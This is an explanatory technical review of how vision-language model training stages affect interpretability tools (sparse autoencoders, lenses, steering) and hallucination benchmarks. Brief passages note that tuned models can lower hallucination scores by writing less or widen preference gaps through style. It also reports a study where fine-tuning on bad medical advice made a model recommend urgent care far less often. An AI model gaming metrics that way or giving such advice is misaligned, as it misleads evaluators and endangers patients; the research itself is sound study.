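# How alignment and fine-tuning affect the interpretability of vision-language models

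## Background: how vision-language models are trained, explained and tested for hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually build a VLM by joining a network that already processes images to a language model that already generates text, then training the combination in several stages.

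Each training stage changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and therefore its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. Researchers try to explain a model's behaviour mostly by studying its activations, so training can make a model easier or harder to explain. Training also changes how often a model describes things that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. These are small by current standards. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes open models with up to 235 billion weights, and it is often unclear whether findings from smaller models apply to larger ones.

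### From an image and a question to an answer

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, maps those vectors into the language model's input space. The language backbone, a pretrained language model, then processes the mapped vectors together with the text. The best-known open example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The same group presented its successor, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

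Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a woman talking on a phone and asks, "What is the woman doing?" The encoder, a 24-layer network called CLIP, takes the image at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. It outputs one vector per patch, 576 in total (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A two-layer projector then maps each vector into the input space of the language backbone, Vicuna, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-weight version. From there, the backbone processes the image and text vectors in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in another model family, Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

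Each position in the sequence, whether it holds an image patch or a word, has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds the result of its computation to this vector. Part of that computation is attention, which brings in information from other positions. A mask limits attention to earlier positions, so when the image precedes the question, as here, the image positions receive no information from the question, and attention has to carry image information to the question positions instead. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model selects a token, perhaps "talking", appends it to the sequence and runs again to produce the next one.

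Newer models change this design in ways that affect how they can be studied. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the backbone, so a method that assumes image information enters only at the input would miss some of it.

Many papers also call CLIP a vision-language model, which can be confusing. A CLIP-style model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training moves the summary vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The trained model outputs a similarity score for any image and text, but it cannot write an answer. An explanation of such a model has to account for one number, while an explanation of LLaVA has to account for a string of words, each of which depends on the image, the question and the words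 already written. Results about CLIP are relevant to LLaVA's encoder, but LLaVA has 32 more layers after it.

### The stages of training

Developers start with an encoder and a language model that were trained separately. In the first stage, they train only the projector and keep the encoder and language model fixed, or "frozen". Liu and colleagues used 595,000 image-caption pairs for this stage of LLaVA and compared it to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". The language model is therefore unchanged at the end of this stage.

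The next stage, instruction tuning, trains on examples that consist of an image, an instruction and a target answer, and it changes the backbone's own weights. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues collected 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that involve reasoning. GPT-4 wrote the answers without access to the images, using human captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, so any plausible details it added went into the training data without being checked against the images. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples to train the projector and 665,000 for instruction tuning, including short-answer questions from academic datasets. The whole run took about a day on eight graphics processors, which partly explains why so many academic studies start from LLaVA-1.5.

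The third stage trains the model on comparisons or scores instead of fixed target answers. In their survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that few leading models had gone through this stage rigorously. That has since changed, at least among the larger open families. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning after supervised tuning. Qwen3-VL's developers followed supervised tuning with distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) and reinforcement learning. This stage can use far less data than supervised tuning. *LoopVL* (2026) reports 16.81 billion tokens for supervised tuning and 0.006 billion for reinforcement learning, a ratio of about 2,800 to one.

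The last stage is targeted fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, such as reading medical scans. Often someone other than the original developer does this, with far less data and computing power.

Vision-language models differ in which weights they train at each stage. LLaVA's encoder stays frozen throughout. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the typical current recipe as updating all components during instruction tuning, while *V-GIFT* (2026) lists both practices as common. Models differ more in the scale of training. After training the projector alone, Qwen3-VL's developers trained every weight on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens of mixed text and images before supervised tuning. Comparing the language model before and after visual training therefore shows the effect of a light modification in LLaVA, but of a second pretraining in Qwen3-VL. Some developers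 introduce images early in the language model's own pretraining, so there may be no text-only version to compare against.

The word "alignment" has different meanings at several of these points. Developers often call projector training "vision-language alignment", and they also call the preference stage "alignment", meaning alignment with what people want. In *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also distinguish representational alignment, the degree to which an image and its description occupy nearby regions of the model's internal space, from behavioural alignment, the model's ability to give accurate answers about images. They argue that representational alignment typically supports behavioural alignment. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from the definitions.

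### What each kind of training optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a given target answer, and instruction tuning is its usual form in VLMs. Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target answer. For one example the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t}),$$

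where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token. A target token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.693 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 only 0.105. Developers differ in how they average over a batch. *LoopVL* weights every answer token equally, while Wang and colleagues give each token in a long answer less weight, so that long answers count for more than short ones but less than in proportion to their length.

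The SFT loss is computed only on answer tokens. Training shapes the vectors at image positions only through their effect on later words, so nothing in the loss directly pushes them to resemble the vectors of words with the same meaning. SFT also never marks one description as worse than another. If a target description mentions a chair that is not in the picture, training makes the model more likely to mention a chair.

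Preference optimisation supplies the missing contrast. Its most used form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training example holds a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to maximise its score, with a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem. For a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

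$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice. It depends only on the prompt, however. The standard statistical model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. With the image added to the prompt, what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right]\right),$$

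where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the model equals its reference and both logarithms are zero. If training then raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 relative to the reference and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the bracket is $2 - (-3) = 5$, the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. This pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.38, so it has less effect on further training. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get a larger weight.

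The loss depends only on the gap. If the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the model would have become less likely to give the preferred answer. The gap can also widen for reasons unrelated to the image. If preferred answers tend to be shorter or more cautious, a model can widen it by changing its style. According to Yu and colleagues, a variant called mDPO is designed to address both problems, with one term that anchors the probability of the preferred answer and another that counters neglect of the image.

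Reinforcement learning proper lets the model generate its own answers during training and scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, samples a group of answers to each question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while limiting the size of each step and penalising drift from the reference model. The group average replaces the second large network that older methods needed to estimate the expected reward. A group whose answers all receive the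 same reward gives no signal about which answer to favour.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, determines which weights change and works with any of these losses. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ beside it, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original. This reduction makes targeted fine-tuning practical on modest hardware. LoRA is also convenient for interpretability because the entire change to a layer is the single product $BA$, which a researcher can inspect or subtract.

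### Tools for looking inside

Researchers developed most interpretability tools on text models or image classifiers, then applied them to vision-language models. The simplest is the linear probe. A researcher records a layer's activations for many labelled inputs, such as images with and without a dog, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

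Another approach, often called the logit lens, interprets activations using the model's output vocabulary. The researcher takes a vector from a middle layer, applies the output matrix that normally comes after the last layer, and looks at which tokens score highest. For an image patch that shows a phone, the result can be a word such as "phone". The method assumes that the middle layers and the last layer represent information in roughly the same way.

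Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make no such assumption and learn their own dictionary. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, set out the standard form:

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

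The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations $f(h)$, which pushes most of them to zero. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for instance "object to the left of another". SAEs are also useful for model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. Naghashyar and colleagues caution that an SAE does not completely decompose a model and that its features can be more interpretable in some training runs than in others.

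Two kinds of heat map are used to show which parts of an image matter. An attention map shows how much weight a position gives to each image patch. These maps take little compute to produce, but a large weight does not prove that the patch affected the answer. Some attention patterns survive instruction tuning. A gradient map shows how much the answer's score would change if each patch changed very slightly, so it measures influence more directly, but only for changes that small.

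With the remaining tools, researchers alter the network's internals and observe the effect. In ablation, they switch off a component, such as one of a layer's attention heads, and measure what the model can no longer do. In steering, they add a vector to the activations to push the model towards a chosen behaviour, such as describing colours. Interventions give the most direct evidence about causes, but a large one can put the network into states that no ordinary input would produce. Researchers can then mistake the resulting damage for evidence of what the component does.

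### Three senses of "interpretable"

Suppose a model is shown the picture of the woman on the phone and writes that she is sitting on a bench that isn't there. At least three different findings could lead someone to call the model interpretable.

A representation is readable if a tool can recover what it stands for, for example by decoding "bench" from the activations at some position in the middle layers. A behaviour is localised if it traces to a few components, as when switching off five attention heads removes the bench from the caption and leaves the rest intact. An explanation is faithful only if it identifies the evidence that the model used. Suppose a heat map highlights the pavement beneath the woman, and a researcher claims that the model mistook it for a bench. If the bench stays in the caption after the researcher blanks out the pavement, the word probably came from somewhere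 else, perhaps from the preceding words "sitting on a".

One of these properties can be present without the others. A concept may be readable at a layer whose output later layers ignore, a behaviour may depend on a few heads whose activations nobody can put into words, and a heat map may look sensible to a human viewer but be wrong about the cause. Probes, vocabulary readings and SAEs mostly give evidence of readability, while ablation tests whether a behaviour is localised. To test faithfulness, researchers have to test the explanation itself, usually by altering the evidence it points to. Since a training stage could improve one property and worsen another, the claim that tuning makes a model "more interpretable" is too vague to check until someone specifies which property is meant.

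### Measuring hallucination

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports a captioning system, older than current VLMs, that named a bench that was not there. Models also make finer errors about attributes, such as calling a green apple red, and about relations, such as placing a cup beside a plate when it is on top. One suspected cause is the language prior, which is what the model would say from the text alone. Shu and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a green tomato red because most text about tomatoes describes ripe ones. Rohrbach and colleagues had tested this idea on the older systems by checking whether their errors matched the guesses of a language model that had no access to the image. The systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that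 matched those guesses.

Their study also provided early evidence that the choice of training objective can increase hallucination. Captioning systems of the time learned from reference captions, and developers often trained them further with reinforcement learning to maximise CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. For one leading system, this extra training raised the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

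That share is one of the two scores in CHAIR, a metric that Rohrbach and colleagues proposed and researchers still use. CHAIR-S is the fraction of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR-I is the fraction of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated. Suppose four captions mention 20 objects in total, and two of the captions contain three hallucinated objects between them. CHAIR-S is then 2/4, or 50%, and CHAIR-I is 3/20, or 15%. CHAIR determines which objects are present by combining the object labels and human captions in MSCOCO, a public dataset. It covers 80 object types and their synonyms. As *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out, it misses hallucinated objects outside that list, such as an invented lamp-post.

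POPE, introduced by Li, Du and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measures whether a model answers correctly when asked if a named object is in an image. Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, by how frequent they are in the dataset, and by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last set is usually the hardest because it tests the associations that a language prior would supply. A model that always says yes gets an accuracy of 50% but an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 67, and one early model in the study scored almost exactly that. The original LLaVA also tended to answer yes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lack of short-answer questions in its training data. Tuning can therefore raise a POPE score by correcting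 a bias towards yes, without changing what the model extracts from images.

Three other benchmarks appear often. AMBER measures hallucination about objects, attributes and relations, using both free descriptions and yes-or-no questions, and checks the output against human annotations. MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers to 96 open-ended questions for informativeness and hallucination. Much like CHAIR, Object HalBench measures the share of detailed descriptions that contain hallucinated objects and the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, but it uses a language model to extract the objects from the text.

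A model can lower any score based on free descriptions by writing less. If each mentioned object had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three objects would contain an error 14% of the time and one with ten objects 40% of the time. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied only the wording of the request. LLaVA averaged 64 words and had a CHAIR-S of 32.7% when asked for "a short caption", compared with 91 words and 62.7% when asked for "a brief description". Its CHAIR-I also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so the added text was less accurate per object. Recent studies such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) use one fixed request for a detailed description and a cap of 512 new tokens. This removes the effect of wording, but a tuned model can still write less than the original. A fall in CHAIR is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the length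 of the captions or the number of real objects they mention.

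## Do tools built for the language model still work after visual training?

Some of the text-only models used as VLM backbones already have published probes, steering vectors and SAE dictionaries with a written label for each feature. Reusing these tools would save a lot of work. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate that Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, took about 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Relabelling its features for a changed version of the smallest model would take roughly half a million requests to a language model.

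Researchers can also test what visual training does by applying a tool built on the text-only model, unchanged, to the VLM and checking whether it still works. If a direction that meant "red" in the text model also makes the VLM describe things as red, training has kept that direction. A failure is harder to interpret because training may have moved the representation, the image information may never have taken that form, or the tool may not suit the layer it was applied to.

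The result also depends on whether visual training updated the backbone. If the backbone was frozen, its text features are unchanged, so the test shows only whether image vectors activate them. Tuning the backbone may change the features themselves. Much of the evidence comes from frozen backbones.

### Text features in a frozen language model

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with about 2 billion weights and 26 layers. They trained only a linear projector between the two, using LLaVA-1.5's two-stage recipe. The resulting model works, but not especially well, with 72.6% accuracy on POPE compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5.

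They then passed the activations at image positions through Gemma Scope and measured three things at each layer: the SAE's reconstruction error, the fraction of its features that were active, and whether the feature labels matched the image. To check the labels, they discarded features that fire on a large share of inputs, took the three strongest remaining features, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of their labels described something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18. In earlier layers, the error was high, too many features were active, and the labels seldom matched.

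Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where image tokens did not come to resemble text at any depth. They conclude that natural alignment depends on the language model. However, the SAEs for the two model families came from different projects, which may account for some of the difference.

Their own method, VISTA, changes the training of the projector so that the old dictionary fits. It adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the usual loss:

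$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\left\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l\right\rVert_2^2,$$

where $e^l$ stands for the activations at image positions in layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of constrained layers, here the first five. The encoder and the language model stay frozen. With this loss, image tokens matched the statistics of text from the first layer onwards in all three language models. For Gemma-2-2B with an encoder called DINOv2, the rate at which feature labels matched the image roughly tripled.

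A loss that rewards good reconstruction could improve these measures without making the features affect the output, so Kravets and colleagues also tested steering. In 100 photographs, they selected the patches that covered one object, then subtracted the text feature for that object or added the feature for another. A language model scored each new description 2 for a clean change, 1 for a change with invented details and 0 for a failure. VISTA with DINOv2 averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement. A projector trained without the extra loss averaged 0.22 for removal and 0.06 for replacement.

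The comparison with earlier methods is less clear. The best of these, which steer CLIP with SAEs trained on CLIP, scored 1.06 and 0.99. VISTA with CLIP scored 0.40 and 0.18, worse than CLIP without the extra loss, so the encoder accounts for much of the advantage. In the CLIP-based model, the image position that most strongly activated an object's feature fell inside that object's bounding box 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. Even successful edits often introduced errors. In 49 of the 100 removals with DINOv2, the new description contained details absent from the photograph. In one example, removing a cat from a couch replaced it with a person in a white shirt.

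The extra loss had no consistent effect on hallucination benchmarks. POPE accuracy rose from 76.6% to 84.2% for DINOv2 with Llama and fell from 83.1% to 76.4% for CLIP with the larger Gemma. For CLIP with the smaller Gemma, precision rose from 86.8% to 94.2% while recall fell from 74.5% to 62.4%, which suggests that the model had mainly become less likely to answer yes.

### Old vectors in a tuned language model

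In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested backbones that visual training had changed. They extracted steering vectors from the text-only models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and added them to PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B, the VLMs built from those models. Their most successful method, mean shift, needs only a small set of sentences. It averages the activations of words that express a concept, such as a spatial relation, and subtracts the average for the other words in the same sentences. They chose the layer and steering strength using 500 to 600 questions per task from the CV-Bench benchmark and tested on another 150.

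Accuracy on spatial-relation questions rose from 76.0% to 83.3% in PaliGemma2-3B and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3. The largest gain in counting was 3.3 percentage points. On 150 questions, each spatial gain amounts to 11 extra correct answers and the counting gain to 5, so the counting result could easily be noise. Gan and colleagues then tried five other datasets with the layer and strength fixed. Mean shift raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, SAE vectors by 6.0, probe vectors by 3.9 and a carefully chosen prompt by 1.0. Much of the mean-shift gain comes from CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered shapes, where Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain from mean shift is about 4.6 points.

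This is reasonable evidence that visual training left some old directions usable, though it is stronger for text positions than for image positions. On spatial relations, mean-shift vectors added only at text positions improved scores by 4.0 to 7.3 points in the three models, while those added only at image positions changed scores by 2.7, −0.7 and 3.3 points. The effect may also be less specific than the vectors' names suggest, since a vector for attributes also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations. The main comparisons are with prompting and do not include random vectors of the same size.

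Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, did include random vectors, and the result at image positions was negative. They studied LLaVA-Next 7B, whose developers tuned the Vicuna backbone on images. Linear probes recovered an image's class from the average activation at its image positions, about as accurately as classifiers trained on the representations of specialised image encoders. To check whether the model uses such directions, they subtracted one class's average activation from another's and added the difference at every image position. Steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting.

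Rajaram and colleagues found that directions derived from text steered the model no better than random vectors. They tested two kinds, one built from the output vectors of the class names and the other from the model's activations when given those names. Both came from the tuned model, so changes to Vicuna's text features during tuning cannot explain the failure. The result indicates that images and words do not share these directions in the layers where steering has an effect.

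That effect fades with depth. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image positions to zero at a single layer, the coherence of the output was severely damaged in early layers but barely affected after layer 12 of 32. A coherent description can still be wrong, but steering also became weaker in later layers. Both results suggest that the model has moved most of the image information it needs to the text positions by about layer 12.

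New SAEs were trained on the tuned model at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using a mix of image and text tokens, to look for a wider range of features. Human raters counted a feature as multimodal if the images and text that activated it had the same meaning. The share of multimodal features grew with depth. If the same pattern holds in other models, image tokens resemble text most closely in the layers where they matter least to the answer. A dictionary trained on the original language model would then become readable on image tokens too late to explain much.

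Gan and colleagues report one result that seems to conflict with this. They showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added the text-only model's "red" feature at image positions in layer 20. As they strengthened the feature, the most likely answer moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The difference could be because PaliGemma2, unlike LLaVA-Next, lets image positions attend to the question, or because a single colour is a much easier target than an object class. No study has varied these two factors separately.

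### Why image tokens look unreadable in early layers

The logit lens often returns word fragments or punctuation for image tokens in the first layers. This is partly because some of these tokens carry nothing specific to the image, so no readout should find a meaningful word in them. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40% of the image tokens entering the language model are of this kind. Some, called sink tokens, are nearly identical from one picture to the next and may absorb spare attention. Others attract little attention and have almost no influence. Removing the sink tokens from LLaVA-1.5 left its average benchmark score essentially unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7.

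For the remaining 60%, the choice of tool matters a great deal because the logit lens suits only the late layers. Fan and colleagues used the embedding lens, which compares activations with the input vectors of words instead of the output vectors, and recovered object names in early layers where the logit lens failed.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that both lenses compare image tokens with the wrong vectors, because input and output vectors represent isolated words, while an image token may resemble a word in context. They ran about 3 million image captions through each language model and stored the words' activations at eight layers. They then described each image token by the stored vectors nearest to it, so a patch of a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". A GPT-5 judge counted a token as interpretable if at least one of the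 top five matches related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the image. Across 15 VLMs and all layers studied, 68% of tokens were interpretable with this method, compared with 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

The nearest matches for image tokens in early layers came mostly from the language model's middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, even when the tokens had just entered the network. Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from vector lengths. This could explain the poor early-layer results of Venhoff and colleagues, because an SAE trained on text at layer 2 would receive image vectors that resemble text from much later layers. The image tokens would be meaningful, but unlike the text vectors the SAE was trained on.

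LatentLens initially underestimated how interpretable image tokens were in some tuned models. In VLMs with frozen backbones, most combinations had between 60% and 85% interpretable tokens at every layer, while two large tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged only 33% to 35%. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few stored text vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens regardless of the picture. After they rescaled each dimension to correct this, the two models and Qwen2-VL-7B, which had shown a similar drop, stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers. Without the correction, the low scores could have been mistaken for an effect of tuning or model size.

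### Decoding the same tokens by other means

If early image tokens contain concepts that word comparisons miss, the model's own later layers should be able to extract them. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) takes the activation at one position and runs it through the remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position. These layers still apply their nonlinear processing, but any word that appears at the end must come from that one activation. The paper compares this readout with the logit and embedding lenses and with two more elaborate methods, J-Lens and Patchscopes. J-Lens approximates the later layers with one linear map per layer, averaged over many prompts. Patchscopes copies the activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there.

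The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over five tasks involving shapes, colours, objects, attributes and relations. A method succeeds at a layer if the correct word is among its top ten predictions for at least one image token on the object.

| Readout | Success rate, averaged over layers | Average depth of first success, as a share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 4.1% | 66.6% |
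| J-Lens | 13.3% | 82.4% |
| Logit lens | 21.1% | 68.1% |
| Patchscopes | 25.1% | 56.2% |
| iLens | 54.7% | 30.6% |

The gap between iLens and Patchscopes varies by model. On Qwen3.5-9B, iLens succeeded 60.7% of the time and Patchscopes 57.5%. Relations between objects were hard for every method to recover, and iLens recovered only 18.9% of them on Qwen3-VL-8B.

iLens shows that one token contains enough information for the model to arrive at the word "cube", but the early layer may not yet represent the concept. iLens applies most of the network to an early activation, so the later layers might work out the word from information about edges and corners. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also acknowledge that, with attention cut off, the later activations may differ from those in normal use.

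*Decoder-as-a-Probe* partly answers this objection, because its readout is linear. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, fix a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and calculate how small changes in the image vectors would change the model's answer. Averaging these derivatives over a few images gives a matrix $J$. The score for a word $t$ is then

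$$z_t = w_t^{\top} J\,(\hat{v} - \hat{v}_0),$$

where $w_t$ is the word's output vector, $\hat{v}$ is the average of the image vectors on the object, and $\hat{v}_0$ is the same average over the images used to estimate $J$. The difference from the logit lens is that $J$ first translates the image vector into the space of output vectors, and does so for one particular question.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* identified the correct colour 72.5% of the time on Qwen3-VL-4B, with four possible colours and 16 example images for each. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same number of images reached 55.0%, and the embedding lens, which needs no examples, reached 51.7%. The ordinary probe was better at naming objects, at 86.8% against 78.7%. When used to steer the model, directions from *Decoder-as-a-Probe* changed its answer to the intended colour 83.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% for directions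 from the embedding lens.

The embedding lens can therefore read a colour about half the time from directions that barely affect the model. The text-derived vectors of Rajaram and colleagues may have failed for the same reason. Their failure shows that the directions for words are the wrong ones for images at those layers, but image concepts may still have usable directions. J-Lens is linear too, so its low scores on a related model probably come more from averaging over many prompts than from linearity. However, the two studies used different tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

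The readouts thus seem to cause most of the apparent illegibility of early image tokens. The new methods also have limits. When de Senneville and colleagues gave their probe a wide vocabulary, its top prediction matched the model's answer only 28% to 38% of the time. Both methods also rely on the tuned model's layers, so they show what that model can extract from an image token, but not whether the original text-only model could too.

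### What a successful transfer leaves open

Suppose that after visual training an activation equals $3a + 2b$, where $a$ is an old text feature, $b$ is a new visual one, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary from the text-only model contains $a$ but not $b$. It correctly recovers $a$ at strength 3, and steering along $a$ works as before. A researcher who checked only these two things would conclude that training had changed nothing, although $b$ accounts for 4/13 of the activation's squared length. The missing $2b$ would appear in the reconstruction error, but the error alone would not show what $b$ represents. Researchers have measured this error on LLaVA-MORE, a tuned model.

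An old label can also obscure a new concept. Kravets and colleagues note that a rare visual concept may activate a broader text feature. For example, a dog breed with no entry in the dictionary may activate the "dog" feature, whose label is correct but omits the distinction the model has learned.

Models with frozen backbones can't show whether visual training gives a language model new features, because the language model's weights don't change. SAEs trained only on the tuned model can't show this either. Rajaram and colleagues' SAEs show that LLaVA-Next has features that respond to both images and text, but without matching SAEs for Vicuna, we can't tell which of those features existed before visual training.

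## Comparing named concepts before and after fine-tuning

Examining only the tuned model can also hide features that training suppressed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, using a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. After LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model recommended immediate care in 10.8% of urgent cases, down from 29.0%. The researchers then trained one SAE on activations from both the original and tuned models, so that the same features described each, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed.

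Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had weakened, including one for confusion and mood symptoms and one for burns and toxic exposures. None of the eight was among the tuned model's 20 most active features. Someone who examined only the tuned model would have found the two features that fine-tuning introduced, which ranked first and second, but missed the ones it suppressed. This is partly a result of how the list is made, since a suppressed feature will seldom rank among the most active, so finding such features requires comparison with the original model. Models with 4 to 14 billion weights gave qualitatively similar results.

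Comparing a tuned model with the original still doesn't establish that the particular training data caused a change. In another test, Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to urgent medical questions. This made the original Llama-3.1-8B significantly more likely to recommend urgent care, but had almost no effect on a version tuned on bad medical advice. A placebo version, tuned on unrelated creative writing, did not respond significantly either, so the comparison with the original doesn't show that the bad advice made the model insensitive to the warning.

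### From activations to named concepts

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, compared versions of LLaVA without training an SAE. They picked a target word, such as "dog", collected images for which the model's caption contained that word, and recorded one residual-stream vector per image at a chosen layer.

K-means clustering then sorts these vectors into $K$ groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each centre counts as a concept. In matrix form, $Z \approx UV$, where the columns of $Z$ are the recorded vectors, the columns of $U$ are the concepts, and $V$ gives the strength of each concept in each image.

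Each concept receives two descriptions, or "groundings": the images that activate it most strongly, and the top words that the logit lens gives for its centre. If $T(u)$ is the set of top words for concept $u$, the text-grounding overlap between two concepts is

$$\text{T-Overlap}(u,u') = 100 \times \frac{|T(u)\cap T(u')|}{|T(u)|}.$$

Two concepts that share three of their ten top words have an overlap of 30%.

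To measure what fine-tuning did, the researchers run the same images through both versions. Let $a_m$ be the original model's vector for image $m$, $b_m$ the tuned model's vector, and $A_k$ the set of images assigned to the original concept $u_k^a$. The concept shift vector is the average change over those images:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m), \qquad u_k^s = u_k^a + \alpha\Delta_k.$$

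The shifted concept $u_k^s$ is a candidate for the corresponding concept in the tuned model, and $\alpha$, normally 1, sets the size of the shift.

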